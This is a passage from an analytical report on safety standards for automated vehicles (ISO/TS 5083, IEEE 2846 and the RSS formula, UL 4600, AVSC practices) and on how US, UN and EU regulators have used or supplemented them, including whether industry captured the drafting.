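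The biggest structural addition is the safety case, which ISO ties to a given feature in a given environment. The main clauses follow the order in which a company might build one. The company defines what the feature does, decides how much risk is acceptable and derives safety requirements from that. It then designs the system, checks it against the requirements, validates the whole vehicle and monitors it in use. For a robotaxi, the top claim might be that the service is safe enough for one city. Below that would come a limit on injuries, then requirements for braking and detecting pedestrians, and finally the test results.

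Most of these clauses now state objectives and list requirements and recommendations, and many also give "example solutions", which include white-paper material such as the capabilities. The main text has shrunk from 68 pages in the report to 38, while the annexes have grown from 38 pages to 113. All the annexes are informative, which means that they explain but do not require anything. ISO therefore answered the complaint about vagueness with many worked examples, which developers do not have to follow.

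This matters particularly for machine learning, where the older car standards were weakest. The white paper's appendix explained how to define, specify, test and monitor a neural network, and how to produce evidence for the safety case at each step. The specification has a broader 17-page annex on AI safety, but it too is informative, meaning that it sets no requirements. The specification also includes calculating collision rates, probably the closest it comes to measuring outcomes, only as an example of how to validate a system.

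Another large addition, about eight of the 38 main pages, covers design, prerequisites and assumptions outside the automated system, such as training users, instructing first responders and organising a robotaxi service. This makes sense, because a driverless taxi can depend on remote staff and maintenance as well as software. It could also let a developer assign some of the risk to other people, so a reader of a safety case would need to check that those people have agreed to manage it.

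By this stage the work belonged to a subcommittee whose secretariat is Japan's national standards body. Ward, who heads functional safety at the British engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, writes in *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed* that the firm led the UK delegation, and describes the specification as an emerging global consensus among carmakers, suppliers and regulators. The firm sells training and audits based on the specification, so it has an interest in praising it. The main changes came after national delegations had joined the work, but ISO's foreword lists them without naming who proposed them, and there is no public evidence for crediting a particular change to a particular country.

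### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Clause 6.2 of ISO/TS 5083 leaves developers to define their own risk acceptance criteria. The November 2024 draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), defines such a criterion as one "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". Risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", but the definitions don't specify who decides what those concepts are. As under SOTIF, the criterion can be a number or a principle, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

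The white paper's figures show how much the choice of benchmark can matter. A company that used the American average would accept one fatal crash per 228 million km, while one that used German motorways would accept one per 661 million km, which is almost three times as strict. Both could say their cars matched human drivers. Comparing a car with people driving on the same kind of road would leave companies less choice, but they would still have to decide which drivers, weather and years to include.

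There are good reasons not to put a single number in the specification. It covers systems as different as a parking shuttle at walking pace and a lorry on a motorway, and no one figure would suit both. A committee of engineers also has little authority to decide how many deaths a country should accept. That is arguably a job for governments, which can at least challenge a developer's criterion if the developer has to state it.

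A company can choose a criterion it already expects to meet. An assessor who checks the safety case may confirm that the company met its own target without asking whether the target was adequate. The positive risk balance would have provided a common reference point, but it became weaker with each version. It was the overall goal in 2019. In 2020 ISO described it as one of the concepts a developer "can" consider, and the 2024 draft no longer defines it.

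The clause leaving the level of acceptable risk open is not enough to show whether developers captured the standard. It suits them, but it also has a respectable justification. The public lost a shared benchmark, which is a real loss, though the benchmark had never bound anyone. In exchange, the public gained a requirement that developers define acceptable risk before claiming to have achieved it.

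### The exemption for existing systems

The scope of ISO/TS 5083 excludes any automated driving system "or related elements" that were in operation or under development before publication. Read literally, this exempts every robotaxi on the road in April 2025 and every system then in development. The 2020 report had no such exemption in its scope and didn't need one, because it set no requirements.

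A cut-off of this kind is less suspicious than it sounds. ISO 26262 has a similar one for systems already in production or development. A safety process is supposed to shape a design from the beginning, so requiring the documents afterwards could produce a lot of backdated paperwork without improving safety much. Companies can still apply the specification to older systems, and a regulator or customer could insist on it.

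But the exemption fits automated driving badly. A brake controller has a fairly clear development period, after which the maker produces the same design for years. Developers of automated driving systems keep changing the software, and the scope gives no rule for when an updated system becomes a new one. Because related elements are also exempt, a company might argue that a new vehicle with an older planner is partly outside the specification. The firms with the most experience and the most cars on public roads have the strongest claim to be exempt. For several years, then, outsiders may learn more from a company's statement that it follows ISO/TS 5083 than from what the specification requires of it.

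### Seventeen months to a report, seventy to requirements

| Date | Step | Months since the white paper |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | The companies publish SaFAD | 0 |
| September 2019 | The group applies to ISO | 2 |
| December 2020 | ISO publishes the technical report | 17 |
| May 2022 | ISO marks the report for revision | 34 |
| November 2024 | ISO releases the draft specification | 64 |
| April 2025 | ISO publishes the specification and withdraws the report | 70 |
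| December 2025 | ISO registers a revision of the specification | 77 |

The first stage was quick because the companies had a finished text and a technical report needs fewer votes than a specification. Fürst had hoped to publish a draft by mid-2020, and the final report came out that December.

Turning the report into a specification took another 53 months, about a year longer than SOTIF needed to go from its early version to a full standard. Some of that time went into useful work, including the safety case and better definitions. Still, the industry waited almost six years after the white paper for an ISO document in this line that could contain requirements, and even that was not a full international standard. The 17-month figure is misleading for anyone hoping that a private draft will speed up regulation, because those months produced only guidance.

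ISO registered the revision on 1 December 2025, seven months after publishing the specification. Technical specifications are published partly to gather feedback, so an early revision doesn't necessarily mean this one failed. In June 2026 the project was still at its opening stage, as another technical specification with the same scope and exemption. If the exemption's wording stays the same, the new edition will exempt systems already under development when it is published, making the cut-off several years later.

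## Other private drafts and who controlled them, 2017 to 2023

Like SaFAD, several other safety documents for self-driving cars started in private hands. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology that Intel bought in 2017, published a mathematical model of safe driving, and Intel offered it as the starting point for the IEEE 2846 standard. Edge Case Research, an American safety company, led the drafting of UL 4600. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of carmakers, developers and fleet managers, wrote recommendations for its own industry. Companies strongly influenced all three efforts, but Intel did not get its model made a requirement, and the biggest gap in these texts, the lack of any limit on risk, appears even in UL 4600, which had the most independent drafters.

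### A formula for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out Mobileye's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their target was one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. They ruled out proving safety by counting miles because testing that target would take about 30 billion miles.

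They tried instead to define a good driving decision. No car can avoid every crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway has nowhere to go if its neighbour swerves. RSS has the more modest aim that a car should never cause a crash and should allow for other people's reasonable mistakes. It turns the legal duty of care into equations built on five rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
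- Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule leads to a formula for the minimum safe gap. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind takes a moment to respond and, at worst, is speeding up during that moment. It then brakes until it stops. The gap must be at least:

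d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's acceleration during that time, and b_r and b_f are the two cars' braking rates. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

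Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 m before it brakes, by which time it is doing 31 m/s. The front car needs 56.25 m to stop. The rest depends on how hard the rear car can be relied on to brake:

| Rear car's assumed braking | Its braking distance | Minimum gap | Gap in time | Cars per lane per hour |
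|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 120 m | 79 m | 2.6 seconds | About 1,280 |
| 6 m/s² | 80 m | 39 m | 1.3 seconds | About 2,450 |

The last column assumes that every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum gap. Raising only the braking figure halves the gap and nearly doubles the road's capacity, so a company has a commercial reason to prefer the higher figure. But the car has to be able to brake that hard. If engineers assume 6 m/s² and a heavily loaded car with worn brakes manages only 4 m/s², it could hit the stopped car ahead at about 64 km/h.

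The gap also depends on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. Raising that figure from 8 to 10 m/s² adds 11 m to either gap. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would require a gap of 135 m with the weaker brakes, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. They argue that regulators should set the values, because the values determine what one driver may assume about another.

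RSS comes with a proof that, given the right values, a car that responds properly whenever the gap becomes too short will never hit the car in front, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this for movement along the lane with a computer theorem prover, and carried the result over into working code. The proof covers only the car's decisions, so it doesn't apply if the camera fails to detect the car ahead. Even so, RSS with agreed numbers would have been close to an outcome requirement, because an inspector could have measured the gap and compared it with the formula.

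### What Intel stood to gain

Intel had good commercial reasons to want RSS in a standard. Claims Journal (2017) reported that industry-wide adoption would speed up the validation of self-driving technology and so help Intel sell chips. It would also settle arguments about blame in crashes, such as when a human driver cut in sharply and a self-driving car hit them from behind. The human would be at fault under the rules.

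The company promoted the model in several places at once. SaFAD, which Intel had signed, featured RSS under its drive-planning element, according to the release *Intel and Auto Industry Leaders Publish New Automated Driving Safety Framework*, published by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance. Mobileye's *RSS fact sheet* reports that the China ITS Alliance, a standards body under the transport ministry, approved a proposal to use RSS as the framework for its own standard.

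In a submission to the US Congress, Intel (2020) asked that manufacturers continue to certify their own vehicles and that future test procedures include a "repeatable and deterministic (vs. probabilistic) safety model". RSS is a model of this kind, and the wording would have been inconvenient for a company that relied on statistical evidence.

The most promising route was the IEEE, which approved a project in December 2019 and named Jack Weast as chair. Weast worked for Intel, was Mobileye's vice president for standards, and had co-written SaFAD. According to Intel's *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (2019), the project would produce a formal mathematical model of decision-making, with a test method and tools for checking whether a car conformed. It would start from RSS, and the IEEE expected to publish within a year.

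### How the formula dropped out of IEEE 2846

The working group first met on 30 January 2020 at an Intel campus in San Jose. Intel presented RSS, and Nvidia presented a rival model called Safety Force Field (SFF). *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar aim, to guarantee that a car doesn't contribute to an unsafe situation. Relations between the two companies were poor. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* had called SFF "an inferior version of RSS dressed in green and black". According to Calcalist's *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO*, Mobileye's chief executive said Nvidia had approached the company about working together in 2018 and then backed out.

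Money was also at stake. According to the minutes (IEEE, 2020), Intel had granted and pending patents on RSS, and Nvidia had pending patents on SFF. Both agreed to provide letters of assurance, in which a patent holder states its position on licensing. A standard that required either model could still have left every other developer dependent on a competitor's patents. Someone at the meeting proposed avoiding this by agreeing on reasonable assumptions outside any particular model, since nearly all the models needed them.

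The plan then shrank in stages:

| Date | Planned or published content |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | A formal mathematical model, with a test method and tools |
| Mid-2020 | A minimum set of assumptions, ways to verify their use, and an example model |
| End of 2020 | Assumptions, common attributes of existing models, and ways to show conformance |
| April 2022 | Assumptions as the only requirement; attributes, verification methods and examples for information |

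The example model was still in scope when the group produced its July 2020 poster, *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (IEEE, 2020). By the end of the year, the draft had three main sections, none of which was an example model, according to IEEE's status report (2021). The group had by then reviewed RSS, SFF, Rulebooks and several other approaches.

Weast ran the group with two officers elected by its members, Qi Hommes of Waymo as vice chair and Kevin Gay of Uber as secretary (IEEE, 2020). About 30 organisations took part with one vote each, according to Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*. They included carmakers, chip companies and ride-hailing firms, and NIST joined in the second half of 2020. This "entity" process differs from ISO's, in which experts are supposed to act as individuals. Megaproject quotes the IEEE's explanation that the entity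 process lets governments and corporations "ensure their organizations' interests are represented".

Some of RSS remained in the standard. The standard's list of attributes for a safety model includes defining hazardous situations and proper responses, terms very close to those in Mobileye's paper. It also shares Mobileye's underlying idea that a driver should plan for the reasonable worst case, not the theoretical one. But the attributes are informative, and the standard does not require the formula.

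Intel didn't keep the chair either. Weast stepped down after publication, and Francesca Favaro of Waymo became acting chair (IEEE, 2022). At the first meeting, Waymo had been undecided about joining. In January 2023 the officers came from Uber, Waymo and Zoox (IEEE, 2023). The eight voting companies named in May 2026 include Nvidia but not Intel or Mobileye (IEEE, 2026).

### Assumptions without numbers

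IEEE 2846 sets out common driving situations and, for each, the properties of other road users that a developer must consider. When one car follows another, the developer must assume a maximum braking rate for the car in front. The overview by IEEE (2022) expresses this limit as β ≤ β_max but gives no value for β_max. It also gives only symbols for the limits on a pedestrian's speed and a cyclist's sideways acceleration.

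In the worked example, the front car's braking rate of 8 m/s² is therefore the kind of assumption that IEEE 2846 covers, but the developer picks the number. The choice between 4 and 6 m/s², which halved the gap, concerns how hard the developer's own car brakes, so it falls outside the standard's assumptions for following another car, which are about other road users. IEEE 2846 does include a minimum braking rate for a scenario where someone is behind the automated car, but it gives no value there either.

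The overview argues that other standards ensure only that a company builds to best practice, while "only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk". But that framework leaves the important parts unspecified. An assumption must be "reasonably foreseeable", which means technically possible and with a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence", but the definition does not set the rate. The verification methods have no pass or fail criteria for a given scenario. IEEE also excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope, and warns that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system in all scenarios.

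Weast said governments should set the missing values. In IEEE SA's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, he compared the values to speed limits, which regulators set for each road according to the risk they will accept. The group had found only two such values in existing rules. Germany allowed a car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a UN regulation on automated lane-keeping treated any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

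This was a reasonable division of labour, but in the meantime it left developers to choose from a wide range of defensible options. The group's review of 30 technical documents found average pedestrian speeds of about 1.5 m/s at crossings and a top running speed of 12.4 m/s. A car that allowed for a sprinter behind every parked van would have to drive very slowly in town, but one that assumed an average walker would be going too fast if a child ran out.

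Certad Hernandez, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) later used recorded traffic to derive numerical limits for the assumptions, and in 2024 the IEEE published guidance on finding and validating values. Neither the paper nor the guidance makes one set of values compulsory. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) notes that IEEE 2846 still has no procedure for assessing conformity and doesn't prescribe how the automated car should behave. The standard also doesn't guarantee that two conforming cars will be safe with each other.

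The standard took 28 months after project approval, rather than the year Intel's announcement had suggested. In that time it changed from something an inspector could have tested on the road to a checklist for engineers.

### UL 4600 and its long list of prompts

The lead technical contributor to UL 4600 was Philip Koopman, chief technology officer of Edge Case Research and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, his colleague Mike Wagner gave a talk at a UL event. Deborah Prince, who managed standards at UL, then began discussing a new standard with Wagner. UL published it on 1 April 2020.

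UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. "We're standardizing the safety case." As under ISO/TS 5083, the developer has to back up a broad claim, such as Uber's claim that its vehicles were safe enough for public roads.

Most of the 281 pages are meant to stop developers from forgetting things, and Koopman called the result a list of "Did you think of that?" items. Each clause is a requirement, followed by "prompt elements" that are mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The prompts include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. For the tyre treads, a developer might present test results or explain why its sensors don't depend on contrast.

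UL 4600 goes further than ISO 26262 towards addressing the problem of incomplete specifications, because it gives engineers a long list of lessons that others learned from experience. The list can't cover everything, and a developer could give a weak answer to every prompt. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) stated that UL 4600 defines no pass or fail criteria for safety and does not cover road testing or acceptable levels of risk.

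Under UL 4600, a developer audits itself and then has an independent assessor, who can be an employee, examine the safety case. In the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman explains that the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while the developer's own experts do the substantive technical assessment. Koopman encouraged companies to use an outside firm, but they don't have to. When the assessor signs off, Koopman told Mobility Engineering, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". Companies don't get a certificate and don't have to announce the result.

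Koopman reported that people complained about the standard's length because they assumed they would have to do everything in it. He replied that "you only have to do the stuff that matters", which answers the complaint but also gives the developer a lot of discretion over what matters. Nat Beuse, Uber's head of safety and a supporter of the standard, conceded that nobody could pick it up and design a vehicle to it.

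More seriously, an outsider can't tell much from a company's statement that it conforms. The company chose the level of risk, may have employed the assessor and can keep the safety case private. A good internal assessor would still catch plenty of mistakes, but someone deciding whether to let the car into their city would have to trust the company's statement without being able to check it.

A panel of 31 experts voted on the text after outsiders submitted hundreds of comments. Its members came from developers such as Argo AI, Aurora and Uber, from Intel and Nissan, and from the US Department of Transportation, the insurer Liberty Mutual, universities and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. Koopman, who led the writing, also had a vote. Anyone can read the standard online for free after registering, which makes it much easier to criticise than most ISO documents.

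Edge Case Research had its own commercial interest. In a presentation of the standard to a mine-safety group on the company's behalf, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) wrote that "developers need products to collect evidence" for a safety case. A standard requiring safety cases would help create a market for those products. This interest doesn't mean the requirement is bad, and safety cases long predate the company.

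### The AVSC's recommendations

The AVSC started in 2019 as a programme of SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of SAE International. Automotive Engineering (2025) lists Aurora and General Motors among its members. Torc Robotics and Zoox joined in 2023, according to AVSC's *Consortium Works to Advance Safer Testing, Development, and Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (2023). The kinds of member it describes do not include insurers, consumer groups or universities.

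The group's selling point is speed. *Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium navigates the future* (SAE Update, 2024) explains that the group's small membership can agree faster than many standards committees. Its "best practices" are voluntary and free to download. They focus on what a developer should do and leave the "how" to the individual company (SAE Update, 2023).

Some of these practices are quite specific. One from June 2020, summarised by Connected Automated Driving, recommends that every fleet-managed Level 4 or 5 vehicle carrying passengers have an emergency feature that passengers can activate from inside. Another concerns performance thresholds, and one from 2025 describes how to design and evaluate safety inspections. A passenger can easily check whether a robotaxi has an emergency button, but not whether it complies with most of IEEE 2846.

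SAE can draw on the AVSC's practices when it writes its own standards, and the AVSC wants it to. It is hard to establish how much SAE has done so, because the AVSC and SAE's magazine describe the influence in general terms. It is also difficult to trace a particular AVSC text into a particular SAE standard, as one can trace SaFAD into ISO/TR 4804. It is safest to conclude only that the practices have been available to SAE's committees.

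In the meantime, AVSC documents benefit from SAE's name. SAE's online catalogue carries them, with the consortium as the "issuing committee". Jost's *SAE releases latest best practice for automated vehicle safety* credits SAE in the headline and explains in the text that the practices are "possible precursors to standards". A hurried reader could easily mistake advice from a group of developers for a standard that a wider committee has approved.

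The consortium previews each new practice to NHTSA at quarterly meetings before publication. SAE Update (2024) describes these meetings as a chance for feedback, but NHTSA has no vote and the members can ignore its comments.

### The evidence for capture

Counting seats and first drafts makes the industry look firmly in control:

| Document | Who wrote the starting text | Who decided on the final text | What developers still decide |
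|---|---|---|---|
| SaFAD, later ISO/TS 5083 | Eleven companies | The companies, then national standards bodies | The acceptable level of risk |
| IEEE 2846 | Intel offered RSS | About 30 organisations, mostly companies | The value of each assumption and how the car responds |
| UL 4600 | Edge Case Research, with UL | A panel from industry, government, insurance, universities and a consumer group | The acceptable level of risk and whether to use an outside assessor |
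| AVSC best practices | Member companies | Member companies | Whether and how to follow them |

Intel had a great deal of control over the start of IEEE 2846. It held the chair, had a finished model (RSS) and patents, and hosted the first meeting. Yet the final standard works as well with Nvidia's SFF as with RSS. There is no public record of a vote against RSS, so Intel may have given up the formula willingly to keep the other participants involved. Either way, Nvidia and the others had no reason or obligation to accept a standard built on a competitor's patents.

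Rivals seem to have checked one another here, as defenders of industry-led standards often say they do, but rivalry only protects the public where the rivals want different things. Nvidia had a strong interest in stopping Intel's formula from becoming compulsory. No developer had a comparable interest in demanding a minimum following distance, a maximum injury rate or a compulsory outside audit, because each of these would have constrained its own cars too. None of the four drafts required any of them.

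That pattern fits capture by the industry as a whole but doesn't prove it. Proof would need something like a proposal for a numerical limit that the companies voted down, and neither the minutes of the first IEEE meeting nor the 2020 status reports describe one. There is also some evidence against capture. In 2017 Mobileye's engineers asked for regulators to set the values, and Weast was still asking in 2022. A company that mainly wanted to avoid binding numbers would be unlikely to invite them, although Intel's request to keep self-certification shows that it wanted the numbers without an authority approving each design.

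UL 4600 is the best available comparison. An outside specialist led the drafting, and the panel included a consumer advocate, an insurer and a government department, but the standard has no limit on risk either. Developers on the panel might have blocked one, but a simpler explanation is that in 2020 there had been very little driverless operation from which to derive a limit, and the panel had no more authority than ISO's engineers to set one. If that explanation is right, a committee with fewer company employees would probably also have set no limit.

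The rule making outside assessors optional is more suspicious, because an assessor doesn't need a theory of acceptable risk and other industries use them routinely. The rule saved developers money and kept their designs confidential, but it meant the public could not count on an independent check. It also went against the commercial interest of testing firms, including UL's own commercial arm, which Koopman named as a possible assessor. Of all the clauses in these documents, this one comes closest to favouring developers over the public. There is no evidence of who asked for it, and Koopman may simply have judged that more companies would use the standard if it cost them less.

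The other common defence, that only the industry knew enough to write the rules, was true of some things, such as how a planner behaves after a sensor fails, but much less true of the numbers. Public research covers how hard cars brake and how fast people run, as the IEEE group's own literature review showed, and three academics could extract limits from a traffic dataset. Expertise is a good reason to give companies seats on a committee, but it doesn't explain why developers should have the last word on how closely their cars may follow other people's.

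On balance, no single company captured any of the three documents that went through a standards body. Capture by the industry as a whole is plausible but unproven, and the case for it rests more on what the texts leave out than on what they contain. The AVSC is the clearest example of industry control, but its members were writing voluntary advice for themselves. This would become capture of a public rule only if SAE or a regulator adopted the advice without changing the parts that suit those members.

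## How governments used the driving standards, 2016 to 2026

The private safety documents for self-driving cars set no limit on risk, which is what a regulator would most need. Governments could make those documents binding anyway, set the missing limits themselves, or rely on powers that don't depend on a standard. The United States has relied mostly on its powers to investigate and recall cars, while the EU and the UN have written their own tests, some with numerical criteria. Among the private documents, lawmakers have borrowed most from SAE's J3016, which defines terms but sets no safety requirements.

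### What US federal law tests

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. No federal authority approves a new design in advance. The standards are designed mainly around human-driven vehicles (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and none of them tests how well a computer drives. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) explains that a company can generally put an automated driving system in a compliant car without asking the agency.

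As a result, a robotaxi built on an ordinary car, with a steering wheel and pedals, needs no federal permission to start operating, while a purpose-built one without pedals needs an exemption, even if it drives better. Zoox got an exemption in July 2026 for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

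NHTSA is now removing some of these obstacles. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles without manual controls. The required stopping distances would stay the same, and the parking brake would still have to hold the car for five minutes on a 20% slope. Federal law therefore sets outcome requirements for a robotaxi's brakes but not for when the computer should apply them.

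NHTSA could not simply turn ISO 26262 or UL 4600 into a federal standard. The Vehicle Safety Act requires standards to be stated in objective terms, so that different testers can reach the same result. They can do that when measuring a stopping distance, but whether a hazard analysis was thorough is a matter of opinion. In 2025 NHTSA wrote that the data, methods and metrics for standards on automated driving performance "do not yet exist".

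### Naming standards without requiring them

NHTSA has pointed companies to private standards for a decade. In its 2016 policy, it asked developers for a voluntary safety assessment covering 15 topics, which it cut to 12 in its 2017 guidance. In both documents, it encouraged companies to follow industry standards, such as the one for functional safety. In December 2020, the agency asked the public how to build a safety framework for automated driving, and discussed ISO 26262, SOTIF and UL 4600 as possible parts of it. Consumer advocates, New York City and Waymo all replied that NHTSA should collect and review safety cases.

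| Federal document | Legal force | Private documents it used or named |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of 2016 and guidance of 2017 | Voluntary | SAE levels, ISO 26262 |
| Request for comment, 2020 | None | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 (SOTIF), UL 4600 |
| Crash-reporting order, 2021 | Binding | SAE levels |
| AV STEP proposal, 2025 | Voluntary, withdrawn in 2026 | UL 4600, ISO 26262, SaFAD, ISO/TR 4804, AVSC best practices |
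| H.R. 7389, 2026 | Bill | SAE J3016 |

AV STEP, the 2025 proposal, would have given private standards the most weight. Developers who joined the voluntary programme would hire an independent assessor to identify the relevant standards, record full, partial or no conformance with each, and examine the reasons for any departure. The assessor would also review the developer's safety case and how it managed safety. NHTSA did not choose the standards itself because they were still evolving and some overlapped or conflicted.

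The federal proposal's footnotes gave examples, including UL 4600, the 2019 SaFAD white paper, ISO's 2020 report and at least three AVSC best practices. The proposal therefore cited texts that developers had written for themselves, but only as examples.

AV STEP would also have fixed a weakness in UL 4600, which lets a developer use its own employee as the assessor. NHTSA planned to publish much of what participants submitted, so outsiders would have learned more than they can from a company's own statement that it conforms. The agency warned that admission to the programme would still not be "an assurance of safety".

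NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. Crowell & Moring report that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, had warned that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. The National Safety Council, a non-profit group, wanted the programme to be mandatory. Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessor. The agency concluded that few companies would take part. It also pointed to its more recent initiatives, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026).

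The industry's objection was reasonable from its own point of view, because companies with compliant cars could already drive on public roads and AV STEP offered them little beyond paperwork and some public credit. Since they didn't need the program, they didn't have to get the assessor clause weakened and only had to make clear that they wouldn't sign up. A compulsory version would have faced a different problem, because it would have looked a lot like advance approval, which federal law does not provide for.

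### Who will write the first federal test

NHTSA now wants performance standards. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that on 30 July the agency announced a three-year, $5 million consortium, in partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, to gather data for them. The AVSC, the developers' own group, began under this SAE affiliate. The arrangement makes sense because the developers have most of the data, but it also involves an organisation with close ties to them from the start of work on the first federal test of automated driving. The earlier drafts showed how much a starting text can matter.

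NHTSA will still write the rule and must consult the public first. The planned tests would cover specific driving competencies, with metrics to predict and track safety outcomes, but Sidley found that the work was still at the pre-rule stage. Lobbying has already begun. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a client note from the law firm Covington, calls the coming year and a half "a window of uncommon opportunity for industry" to help shape vehicle safety rules.

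A draft bill in Congress, *H.R. 7389* (2026), takes its definitions of Levels 1 to 5 from the April 2021 edition of J3016. Because the bill names a dated edition, SAE could not change the law by revising J3016, but an old definition would remain in place until Congress acted. Another draft (U.S. Congress, 2026) provides for new or updated safety requirements for vehicles with automated driving systems.

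### Reporting, recalls and fines

The strongest federal duty aimed at automated driving was to report crashes, and NHTSA imposed it without a safety standard. In June 2021 the agency ordered named manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated system was in use at the time or in the 30 seconds before. They had one day to report the most serious crashes. A 2025 amendment extended this deadline to five days and removed the duty to report some minor crashes. NHTSA said the lighter order keeps "critical safety information while removing duplicative requirements", as quoted by Crowell & Moring.

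A company that doesn't report properly can be fined. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million after leaving important details of a pedestrian crash out of its reports. NHTSA only needed to show that the reports were incomplete, not that Cruise had broken ISO 26262 or UL 4600.

Recalls work similarly. NHTSA can order one if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, even if the car violates no standard. Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* reports that Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, called this system "elegant and effective". In the AV STEP proposal, NHTSA cited a 2023 Tesla recall as evidence that software that leads a car to break traffic laws can be a defect, although no federal standard covered that software.

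The disadvantage is that the agency usually needs evidence of danger before it can act, and with a new system that evidence may be a crash. States can act earlier. California requires a permit for driverless operation and can suspend that permit, as it suspended Cruise's in October 2023, weeks after the crash.

### Regulation 157 and a minimum following distance

Countries that apply the UN's vehicle rules approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, and an approval in one country generally counts in the others. Regulation 157, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2020, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature for motorways. It originally applied up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h.

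Unlike IEEE 2846, Regulation 157 sets a minimum following distance. At 60 km/h the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle in front, or about 27 metres, which an inspector can measure on a test track. Guidance in the regulation also includes a model of a competent and careful human driver, who needs 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The figures are debatable, but a carmaker can't replace them with its own merely for convenience.

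The regulation also gives ISO's process standards a legal role. The people who assess a manufacturer's safety documents must be competent assessors for ISO 26262 and the early version of SOTIF. The manufacturer doesn't have to follow either standard, but a company that ignored them would have a lot to justify to assessors trained in both.

### What the EU added in 2022

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) goes further and covers fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles in a set area, vehicles on fixed routes and cars that park themselves. Its definitions of "functional safety" and "operational safety" closely match the subjects of ISO 26262 and SOTIF, so the Commission wrote the ideas behind both standards into EU law.

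It also supplied numbers. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a crash if the time to collision is at least:

TTC = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the speed difference between the two vehicles and β is the automated vehicle's assumed maximum braking. The time it needs to start braking is ρ, and τ is the time its brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary automated vehicle the Commission set β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. A vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers can assume only 2.4 m/s², since harder braking could throw them to the floor. Multiplying the time by the speed difference gives the gap at which the duty begins:

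| Speed difference | Passengers belted | Passengers standing or unbelted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.94 seconds, 8 m | 1.90 seconds, 16 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 seconds, 27 m | 3.63 seconds, 61 m |

This rule requires a shuttle to avoid a van that pulls in 40 metres ahead, travelling 60 km/h slower, if everyone on the shuttle is belted, but not if people are standing. The rule therefore divides risk between the people inside and outside the vehicle, which is the kind of decision the industry's drafts left to each developer.

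A numerical requirement in law can still be lenient. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who steps out in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or 1.4 m/s. The IEEE group's review had found that pedestrians averaged about 1.5 m/s at crossings, so many people walk faster than the limit, and a running child is much faster. The general duty to avoid unreasonable risk still applies to them, but the numerical requirement does not. If something hides the pedestrian from view, the vehicle only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

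A manufacturer can depart from the parameters if it documents its own assumptions, shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk and supports this with data from vehicles in use. Unlike under IEEE 2846, it has to start from the Commission's values and justify any change to an authority.

### A legal definition of acceptable risk

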